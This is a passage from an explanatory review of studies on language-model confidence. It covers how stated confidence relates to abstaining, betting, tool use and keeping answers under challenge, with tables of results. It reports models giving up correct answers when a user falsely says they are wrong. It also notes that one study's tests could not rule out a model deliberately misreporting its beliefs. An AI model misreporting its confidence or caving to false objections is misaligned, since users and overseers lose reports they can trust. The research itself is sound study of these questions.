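| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
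| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in every row, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token-probability confidence, the same difference ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and averaged close to zero.

Averaged over the eight rows, stated confidence and token-probability confidence predicted the choice equally well (0.73). Stated confidence has the larger gap because it was worse at predicting correctness, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.71 for token-probability confidence.

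The rating scale also affects the results. When the models gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a grade, the gaps ran from −0.05 to +0.25. GPT-4o's numbers predicted its choices on SimpleQA with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for its grades.

### Two explanations for the gap

A model that simply applies a cut-off to its confidence also produces a gap, as the invented model C did, so Kumaran compares two accounts. In the first, the rating is the model's evidence that the answer is right plus some noise, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a cut-off. In the second, the rating also includes a leaning towards or away from committing that is unrelated to correctness.

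To decide between the two accounts, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts the rating from token-probability confidence, which stands in for the evidence, and then subtracts the prediction from the rating. If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 85%, the remainder is +15 points. Kumaran expects the remainder to predict neither correctness nor the choice if the noise account is right, and to predict only the choice if the rating contains a leaning.

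The results fit the second pattern. For the graded ratings, the remainder predicted the choice in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64 and a range of 0.54 to 0.77. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The effect was much weaker in some models than in others. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the AUROC for the choice fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so the token probabilities already contained most of the information about the choice that was in the ratings.

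However, the noise account can produce the same pattern. If a model applies its cut-off to a noisy rating, the noise also affects its choice. Suppose that evidence and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the model commits whenever their sum is above average. The noise alone then predicts the choice with an AUROC of 0.83, although it carries no information about correctness. The remainder would predict neither correctness nor commitment only if the noise affected the rating but not the choice.

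It is hard to assume here that errors in a model's confidence rating are independent of its choice. These four models always gave their most probable output, which removes most random variation between calls. A rating that is too high must therefore come mainly from something about the question, the answer or the prompt, and the same thing could influence the choice.

The test therefore shows that something other than the measured evidence affects both the rating and the choice, but doesn't identify it. It could be a readiness to commit, or a genuine but mistaken estimate of the chance of being right. For example, a false answer's familiarity could lead the model both to rate it highly and to submit it. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence is more closely tied to the later choice than to correctness.

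The method also assumes that token-probability confidence captures most of the evidence and that a linear fit is enough to remove it. Token-probability confidence explains only 2% to 16% of the variation in the ratings. Any evidence it misses stays in the remainder, which should then predict correctness. The near-chance result suggests that little evidence was left, but the subtraction itself lowers that result when many ratings are identical. Among answers with the same rating, higher token-probability confidence means a higher predicted rating and a lower remainder, so the remainder ranks these answers in reverse order of their token-probability confidence.

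This effect was extreme for Gemma 4, which gave nearly every MMLU-Pro answer a confidence of 100 on the 0-to-100 scale. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness, about as far below chance as token-probability confidence was above it, at 0.79. The grades also take few values, and in several combinations their remainder scored below 0.5. Kumaran treats this reversal as evidence against the noise account, but it may be an artefact of tied ratings. The same artefact usually lowers the remainder's score for the choice, so the link between the two may be stronger than it looks.

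A regression that includes all the confidence measures together avoids the subtraction. Token-probability confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, and the stated measures typically added about 2% each. The better of the two stated measures added 16% to 64% for the model's choice. This supports the view that stated confidence adds little information about correctness but a good deal about what the model will do.

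### Reasoning models

The gap is no smaller in models that reason before they answer. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, and also used Humanity's Last Exam and the hard part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, for these models. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test. The median gap was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the other models.

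The reason for the gap is harder to establish here because each model had its own reasoning in context when it rated its confidence and when it chose whether to commit. A persuasive but wrong argument could have raised both the model's confidence and its willingness to commit.

Token-probability confidence was available for only seven combinations and was a poor measure of the evidence. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer, to catch doubts that disappear once a reasoning model settles on an answer. For the other two question sets, Kumaran took the measure from the end of the reasoning or from the answer itself. In four of the seven combinations, token-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did. After Kumaran removed the variation that stated confidence shared with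 correctness and token-probability confidence, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the choice. This result only weakly supports a leaning separate from the evidence, because controlling for a poor measure of the evidence leaves much of the evidence in place.

### An internal state that foretells the choice

Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations predicted its later choice to commit or abstain. The model received a SimpleQA question with its answer, and Kumaran recorded the activations immediately after the answer, before any prompt about committing or abstaining. Kumaran then fitted two linear readouts, each a weighted sum of the activations, and tested how well they predicted correctness and the later choice on questions not used for fitting.

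The readout for the choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with only 0.66 for the correctness readout. The three confidence measures combined predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the choice that was missing from the ratings and token probabilities. Most of this information appeared only once the model had an answer to assess. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the readouts reached 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. Gemma 3 showed a similar gap after the answer, with 0.95 for the choice and 0.64 for correctness.

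Some of this difference would exist in any model, because the choice depends on the model's activations and the prompt, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have learned. A model that always committed to the answer it estimated was most likely to be correct would show the same contrast if it had learned few of the relevant facts. The result is therefore better evidence that the choice is largely settled early than that it is based on something other than the model's estimate of correctness.

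Kumaran used steering to test whether this state affects the choice. Kumaran built one direction from the difference in Gemma 4's activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from the difference between answers with high and low token-probability confidence. The two directions partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). Kumaran removed the overlap and added what remained of each direction to the activations at the last token of the choice prompt.

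Pushing Gemma 4 along a direction towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often, even with the part of that direction shared with token-probability confidence removed. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Pushing it along the direction specific to token-probability confidence also changed how often it abstained, so the decision to abstain depends on more than the state behind stated confidence.

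Kumaran proposes that the rating and the later choice draw on the same internal state, but does not claim that giving the rating causes the choice. The steering result fits this proposal. However, each condition covered only 200 questions, and Kumaran set the steering strength at the lowest level that reliably changed behaviour. Steering in random directions at the same strength would show how much of the change came from this particular direction.

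### What the answer scores represent

The June preprint uses token-probability confidence as a measure of evidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, a July preprint, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) test whether the scores behind those probabilities behave like evidence. They gave models questions with two possible answers and measured the difference between the answers' raw scores. A large difference means the model strongly prefers one answer, but that preference could come from a habit or an irrelevant cue.

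The test uses a standard model of perception from neuroscience. Suppose someone has to say which of two patches has the higher contrast, and their internal signal equals the true difference plus noise. The signal's sign determines the answer, and its distance from zero determines how likely the answer is to be right. When the true difference is large, noise rarely causes an error, and when it does, the signal is usually only just on the wrong side of zero. So as the true difference grows and the task gets easier, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones.

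A language model gives the same scores each time it sees the same image, so the researchers added noise by varying irrelevant details such as the exact texture of the patches. Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed the predicted pattern on tasks involving contrast, size and shape. Among images with the same true difference, its answers were also more often right when the score difference was larger. Two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, except that on the contrast task, Gemma 3's confidence on wrong answers stayed flat instead of falling. The researchers excluded Gemma 4's results on the size task because the model performed close to chance.

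The pattern also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 had to choose the more populous of two cities, a task closer to SimpleQA because it depends on remembered facts. Qwen was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, but the score difference still behaved as the theory predicts. On questions about blurred scenes of several objects, the score difference again helped predict correctness, but confidence in wrong answers did not fall as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues consider this case unresolved because there is no model of how evidence should build up in such a task.

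These results support using token-probability confidence as a measure of evidence on simple questions answered without reasoning. They don't show that it captures all the evidence on SimpleQA or MMLU-Pro, which the June test requires. The July preprint doesn't measure stated confidence, but its discussion suggests that a stated rating may come from a second evaluation the model makes after choosing an answer. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence would then be complementary measures.

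The July preprint shows that token-probability confidence can also be closely tied to the choice. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was shown its answers to the contrast task again and instructed to abstain on any it rated less than 60% likely to be right. It abstained on 87.7% of them. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were right, compared with 92.2% overall. Its decisions to keep an answer or abstain matched those of a simple cut-off on the score difference in 91.6% of cases, compared with about 78% expected for two unrelated rules with the same abstention rate.

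The researchers call this policy near-optimal. That is a fair description of which answers Qwen kept, but it kept too few. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the instruction. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong answer. With that penalty, submitting every answer would have scored about 0.81 points per question, compared with 0.12 for Qwen's choices.

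### Agreement between the two measures in 30 smaller models

If stated confidence reflects something besides evidence, it should often disagree with token-probability confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) compares the two in 30 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or choosing among exam answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 in the same reply.

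Across individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.135, so one typically explains about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.48 when the researchers compared averages for each combination of model, task and prompt. A model can therefore state higher confidence on average when its token probabilities are higher, but its ratings are little help in identifying which answers are doubtful.

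Instruction tuning raised stated confidence without making it more accurate. The calibration error was 0.29 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.19 in the untuned ones. Stated confidence correlated slightly more with token-probability confidence after tuning (0.17 against 0.12), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Remarks unrelated to the question also changed stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues began some prompts by telling the model that its last answer was full of mistakes, others by praising it, and others with nonsense about a conversation with a toaster. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token-probability confidence. Asking the model to report its internal probabilities did not significantly improve the match.

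The weak correlation seems reliable for models of this size. The researchers used only 200 questions from each of the larger datasets, but when they repeatedly drew new samples of 200, about 94% of the estimates were within 0.10 of the value for the larger pool. Individual models could differ by that much by chance, but an average over so many settings is more stable. The result may not carry over to frontier models, since most of the models tested have 3 to 14 billion parameters.

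The disagreement between stated confidence and token probabilities is also weaker support for a commitment signal than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues did not let the models abstain, so their data can't show whether the part of stated confidence unrelated to token probabilities predicts a choice. Much of the disagreement also has a simpler explanation, which is that many models rated nearly every answer close to 10. Models with more varied ratings tended to show higher correlations.

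Ratings with these faults can still be useful when combined across repeated answers. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times. Choosing the most common answer was 73.1% accurate, while weighting each answer by its rating from 0 to 10 raised accuracy to 78.3%.

### When a strong link is a poor guide

A close link between stated confidence and choice doesn't make either reliable. Gemma 4's stated confidence predicted whether it would withhold an answer on SimpleQA with an AUROC of 0.80, the highest of the eight values for stated confidence. Yet it withheld 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so accuracy on the answers it gave rose only from 57.8% to 58.6%. If all the answers it withheld had been wrong, accuracy would have reached 68%.

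GPT-4o's grades were less closely linked to its choices on the same questions (0.71), but those choices removed errors much more effectively. It withheld 65% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, and 80% of the answers it submitted were right, compared with 64% of all its answers. Because GPT-4o also gave up many more right answers, which model is preferable depends on how harmful a mistake would be and can't be judged from the strength of the link between confidence and choice alone.

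A high rating and a decision to answer are therefore not independent signs that the answer is right, since both may come from the same mistaken state. Rescaling the ratings could lower Gemma 4's average stated confidence to match its accuracy, but it would not change how the ratings rank the answers, and that ranking hardly separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53).

The link still helps predict behaviour. A developer could use Gemma 4's ratings to estimate which answers the model will show to users and which it will withhold. To find out whether those answers can be trusted, the developer would have to compare the ratings with known correct answers. Comparing them only with each model's choices would rank Gemma 4's ratings above GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's choices removed far more of the errors.

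## Experiments with bets, tools and challenged answers

Researchers often don't know how confident a model must be to submit an answer rather than withhold it. A bet sets the confidence threshold in advance. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance, and the user offers a bet that wins a dollar if the event happens and loses a dollar if it doesn't. At that probability, accepting earns 20 cents on average, so a model that acts on its stated probability should accept.

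The same reasoning works at any odds. If a contract costs m dollars and pays one dollar if the event happens, a buyer who gives the event probability p expects a profit of

p − m.

Buying the contract implies a believed probability above the price, and betting against the event implies one below it. Bets at several prices narrow that probability to a range.

A refusal is harder to interpret. The model may not act on the number it stated, may have misread the terms, or may be averse to risk. Someone who believes the event has a 60% chance but values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth counts the same, would still refuse to stake half their wealth on it at even odds, because the expected change in value, 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.5, is about −0.03.

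### Bets against a market price

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' bets with their confidence. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). The preprint has since been retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, but the figures here come from the first version, of November 2025.

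The researchers took 366 open questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's belief both as a stated probability and as the token probability of answering "true" rather than "false". In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, showed it the crowd's forecast as a market price (45.4% for the revenue question) and asked it to bet.

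In one version, the model had to maximise its expected money, which means staking all $100 on whichever side is underpriced according to its belief. In the other, it had to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. The best share of capital to bet on Yes is then given by the Kelly criterion,

(p − m)/(1 − m).

With a belief of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, the model should stake $18.30.

This design deals with risk aversion by telling the model how to value money and requiring it to bet. The researchers also scored which side the model bet on separately from how much it staked. A cautious bettor stakes less but has no reason to switch sides, because the other side loses money on average at any stake.

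The models often bet on the side that was unprofitable according to their own beliefs. No model chose the side its beliefs favored more than 79% of the time under any combination of goal and confidence measure, and the GPT-4o models bet against their beliefs more often than not. The models also sized their bets poorly. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the optimum than betting nothing would have been.

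To check that the models understood the task, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin when the market priced heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. Every other model except Gemma also chose the right side each time, although some bet the wrong amount. Most of the models could therefore compare a known probability with a price.

However, a model could pass this check and still misunderstand the market bets by backing the outcome it considers likelier instead of the underpriced one. If it gives an event a 10% chance and the price is 5%, the profitable bet is on Yes, but a model making this mistake would bet on No. A fair coin can't expose the mistake because neither side is likelier, but the check could expose it by using a biased coin with a 10% chance of heads, priced at 5%.

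The prompts may have caused some of the errors too. The coin prompt includes a worked example in which the bettor puts the probability of Yes at 15% and the market puts it at 25%. The example stakes $13.30 on No, but the Kelly criterion gives $40. The sample prompt for the market questions has a correct example, but it only shows a bet on Yes, which may have made models more likely to bet on Yes. The models' bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 85% to 90%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' actions were consistent with each other, though a shared cue in the prompt could produce the same correlation.

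Showing the price also gives the model new information, since at least 100 people contributed to each forecast. A sensible forecaster might move its estimate towards the crowd's and bet less than its earlier belief implied. That could explain some of the badly sized bets, but not the bets on the wrong side, because a belief that moves only part of the way towards the price stays on the same side of it.

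### Answers under challenge

Challenging a model's answer is another way to test whether it acts on its confidence. Pal and colleagues had the seven models answer questions about code, science, short facts and school arithmetic, then replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", whether or not the answer was wrong. They recorded whether the model kept its answer and separately measured its confidence in that answer.

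Changing an answer after a user objects isn't necessarily a mistake, since the objection is some evidence of an error, so the researchers didn't set a correct rate for it. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A score of 1 means the model kept a larger share of answers in each group than in the next less confident one.

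The table gives this score, calculated with token-probability confidence, and the shares of right and wrong answers that each model kept. All figures are averages over the four question sets.

| Model | Consistency with confidence | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 67% | 52% |
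| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 56% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 50% | 33% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the seven models but ranked fifth in consistency. GPT-4o mini had the highest consistency, but it kept right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the smallest difference of the seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's difference was 33.5 points, although much of that came from the code and arithmetic questions, where it made few errors. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, it kept 43% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones.

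The score can exaggerate both consistency and inconsistency. It ignores the size of the differences, so a model that keeps 50% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones could still score 1. With only ten groups, a score between about −0.65 and 0.65 on a single set of questions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's −0.17 on GPQA, could be due to chance.

The choice of confidence measure can reverse the result. On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.89 with token-probability confidence, which suggests that it gave up its most confident answers most readily. When confidence was instead measured by generating 100 answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the original, Llama scored +0.64 on the same questions.

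The wording of the challenge also affected how often the models kept their right answers, but stronger wording had no consistent effect across models. Gemma kept 87% of its right answers on GPQA when the user asked it to reconsider, but 33% when the user said the answer was incorrect. Mistral kept 22% when asked to reconsider and 63% when asked whether it was sure.

Some simple interventions improved consistency. Telling Llama to stick to its confident beliefs and be flexible about the others raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.75 when confidence was measured by repeated answers. Steering Mistral's activations along a direction that separates keeping an answer from changing it raised its score on GPQA from −0.47 to 0.46.

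The revised version of the preprint adds a setting in which models can call a tool to seek information. A model that acts on its confidence should call the tool more often when it is unsure. But a model may reasonably skip a search that is slow or unreliable, so a tool call is weak evidence of its exact level of confidence unless the prompt states the tool's cost and accuracy. You et al. stated both in their experiment with a paid expert, and their models asked for help when unsure but barely responded to the expert's cost and accuracy.

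### Calibration as a predictor of consistency

Pal and colleagues also tested whether better-calibrated models act more consistently. They compared the models' rankings for consistency with their rankings for calibration and for accuracy or forecasting performance. For the betting experiment, they measured calibration on 127 other Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known.

The first row of the table comes from a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other. The researchers gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second probability with the one they calculated from the model's own estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

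| Type of consistency | Confidence measure | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on evidence | Token probability | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bets, expected money | Token probability | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Bets, logarithmic goal | Token probability | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Bets, expected money | Stated | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Bets, logarithmic goal | Stated | 0.11 | 0.64 |
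| Challenged answers | Token probability | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Challenged answers | Repeated answers | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Calibration strongly predicted whether a model's beliefs were consistent with each other but not whether its actions were consistent with its beliefs. Across the six rows about actions, the average correlation with calibration was 0.04. When the researchers used token probabilities, better-calibrated models tended to bet less consistently.

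Seven models are too few to establish that negative relationship. A rank correlation must exceed about 0.79 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance, and only the one in the first row does. The last row covers just the three open-weight models. Calibration is not a reliable guide to consistent action in these models, but the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

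The scoring of the bets may also disadvantage well-calibrated models. If a model and the crowd are both well informed, their probabilities will often be close, so a small change in the model's belief reverses the best bet. Suppose the price is 45% and the model's belief is 47% on one run and 43% on the next. To maximise expected money, the model should switch from betting $100 on Yes to betting $100 on No. An overconfident model that says 90% and then 86% should bet $100 on Yes both times. With the logarithmic goal, the first model's best bet changes only from about $4 on Yes to about $4 on No, which may be why the negative correlation is weaker under that goal.

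### Choices without assumed preferences

Comparing a model's bet with the optimal one assumes that the model adopts the goal in the prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues avoid this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a February 2026 preprint. They test whether any set of preferences could make the model's choices consistent with the probability it stated. The study of revealed preferences described earlier, by largely the same group, instead estimated a model's penalties from its choices.

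They allow this decision-maker to be imperfect. Given a probability p that a patient has a condition, it picks the chance q of each action to maximise

(average expected value of the actions, given p and q) − C(q),

where C is a term that lets the choices be partly random or biased towards a default. The researchers prove that such a decision-maker could have produced the data if, and essentially only if, the stated probabilities meet two conditions.

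The first condition is that the stated probability must contain everything the model's choices reveal about the patient's true state. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 22 of the first group and 8 of the second have the disease, the 30% is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are sick. But the disease is more common among the patients the model diagnosed, so the model used information that isn't reflected in its stated probability.

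Risk aversion can't explain such a result. A cautious decision-maker might diagnose fewer patients, but if it believes each of the 100 patients has a 30% chance of being sick, it has no basis for diagnosing the sick ones more often than the healthy ones. The researchers prove that this holds even under prospect theory, a leading account of how people overweight losses and distort probabilities.

The second condition is that as the stated probability of a medical condition rises, choices must shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has it. The researchers sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and searched for any set of preferences under which the choices shifted this way from group to group.

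One study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each test used 200 cases, with five repetitions. In one context, the model stated a probability, and in another, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first condition, but the failures were small for the stronger models. To measure the size of each failure, the researchers predicted each patient's true state from the stated probability alone, then added the model's action as a second predictor. Adding the action reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 5% for DeepSeek R1. The averages for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were statistically indistinguishable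 from zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures.

The models did better on the second condition. Their choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more combinations were compatible with the condition but showed no clear increase at every step, and the last, Llama on the fever cases, violated it. When the researchers told the models that they would score the stated probability by its squared error, Llama's probabilities changed most. The other models' probabilities changed no more than they usually do between runs.

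A model can fail the first condition without having a hidden belief that differs from its stated one. If the stated probability is a rounded or noisy version of the belief behind the choice, the choice will add information even though both come from the same belief. Passing both conditions wouldn't prove sincerity. Yamin and colleagues note that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

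### One belief behind many choices

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, preprint, September 2026) treats each response as a noisy reading of a single underlying belief. If that belief is real enough to be useful, an observer who infers it from some of a model's responses should be able to predict the others.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

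For every case, each model gave a numerical probability, two other ratings of likelihood and 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, which presented the same choice in different terms. For example, the model had to decide on the same patient under these instructions:

- screen if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%;
- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not;
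- decide on screening if missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient.

All three have the same threshold. At a belief of 40%, the patient qualifies for screening, the bet gains 0.2 points on average, and the expected loss is 0.6 with screening and 0.8 without. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Comparing the matched prompts can separate a model's belief from its reaction to the wording. If a model states 40% and screens the patient under the first instruction but declines the bet, its belief alone can't explain the difference. It may be averse to bets or have misread the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder don't try to decide between these explanations, and they accept that risk aversion could make the refusal reasonable.

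For each case, they estimated one belief z and related it to each decision by

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z.

The values of a and b could differ between prompts, so a model could require a higher belief to accept a bet than to screen a patient. The fitted threshold for a prompt is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not act. The researchers scaled z to equal the average probability the model would state.

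For the most capable of the nine models tested, this single number predicted responses well. Its predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second underlying number or a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses. Asking such a model for a percentage is therefore a good way to measure the belief that predicts its choices, at least on tasks like these.

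In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones under all three wordings. In two weaker models, Qwen3 32B and, to a greater degree, Gemma 3 4B, they were further from the instructed ones and depended on the wording. Models often required a higher belief to accept a bet. The weaker models' choices still rose with the underlying belief, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a weak model can have a degree of belief that it translates onto a different scale for each kind of question. If so, a refused bet may reflect the translation more than the belief.

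A stricter test supports this account. The researchers fitted the model to two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third, using the instructed threshold and the same a and b. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest language models, even when the researchers also switched to a new domain. The predictions became much worse for the weaker ones, because an observer needed examples of each wording to learn its scale.

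However, all the instructed thresholds were 33.3% or lower, so the results don't show whether the same models would hold back until they were 90% or 99% sure, as the harsher penalties in the abstention experiments required.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model's belief about a case can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a number. They then drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning.

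About half the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had written. Two runs of one model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same facts, and each run can act consistently with its own belief. Predictions of decisions from probability reports, or of reports from decisions, were generally more accurate when the decision and the report followed the same piece of written reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin.

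Tests that elicit a belief and an action in separate runs are harder to interpret because the model's belief may differ between runs. Pal and colleagues asked for a stated probability after one analysis and a bet after another, so some of the mismatches may be between two beliefs rather than between a belief and an action. Repeating each measurement would show how much the belief varies.

### How much capability explains

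The studies by Pal, Yamin and Smolin reach increasingly favourable conclusions. Each tested newer models than the one before, and they have no model in common.

| Study | Models tested | Requirement for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, bets | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small | The bet matches the best one for the measured belief |
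| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Someone with some set of preferences could hold the stated belief and make these choices |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | One inferred belief predicts responses to different prompts |

The best evidence that capability reduces incoherence comes from comparisons within a study, where every model faces the same prompts. Smolin and Wilder found this trend across nine models and three domains. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also had smaller failures than Llama 4 Scout, though that comparison covers only three models. Even in Pal's data, better forecasters tended to bet more consistently in three of the four comparisons. The results for challenged answers fit the trend less well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model but one of the less consistent.

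The different requirements also explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when its belief is above 60%, although the payoffs justify accepting above 33.3%. If the standard is the best bet given the payoffs, the model errs whenever its belief falls between those figures. In Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, the same model is highly predictable, because the fit learns the 60% threshold. A user could therefore forecast the model's behaviour but could not rely on it to follow the stated payoffs.

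The bets also differ, since the market questions required models to compare their belief with a price, choose a side and set a stake, while the matched prompts required only a yes or no. Running the market bets on GPT-5.6 Terra, or the matched prompts on GPT-4o, would show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the easier task.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

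A model can act on every probability it states and still be certain to lose money if the probabilities contradict each other. In their September 2026 preprint, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar measure this incoherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee the forecaster a loss.

In their example, a model gave a stock's next daily return a 40.00% chance of falling in one range, 38.33% in the adjacent range and 81.67% in either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If the model traded contracts at its own prices, it would sell the two narrow contracts for 78.33 cents in total and buy the broad one for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel whatever the return, so it would lose 3.34 cents each time. A model that ignored its forecasts when betting might avoid this loss.

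Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit for 15 models on forecasts about stock returns. It ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to forecast more accurately. But GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than several newer and more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this kind of coherence doesn't always increase with general capability.

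The size of the contradictions also depends heavily on how the researchers ask. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast all 14 related events in one reply, the contradictions almost disappeared. When the prompt added an uninformed guess of 70% from the user, they became much larger.

How well a model's forecasts fit together can therefore vary separately from how well its actions fit its forecasts. Yamin and colleagues found this in their medical cases, where they checked whether a model's overall probability of disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for subgroups of patients. Models that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this check.

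## Whether models use self-knowledge or the look of the question

A model's confidence can match its choices even if neither depends on what the model knows. Suppose a model states low confidence on questions about obscure dates and rare diseases, and also tends to decline them. Its confidence will predict its abstentions, and also its errors, because most models get such questions wrong more often. But the model could do this by estimating how hard each question would be for anyone.

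*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that can predict an error: question-side information, such as the topic or format, which is the same for every model, and model-side information, such as whether a particular model has learned the fact it needs. On many benchmarks, question-side information can predict many errors. For example, if a model is good at science and poor at history, a program can predict many of its errors by flagging every history question. SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", is an extreme case. The correct label for each question is the same whatever the model knows, so the test measures reading comprehension.

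Seo and colleagues isolate self-knowledge by subtracting what question-side information achieves alone from an error predictor's total performance. This is a cautious estimate of self-knowledge, because anything that both kinds of information could predict is attributed to the question. They conclude that existing error predictors rely heavily on question-side information.

### Two models with the same confidence

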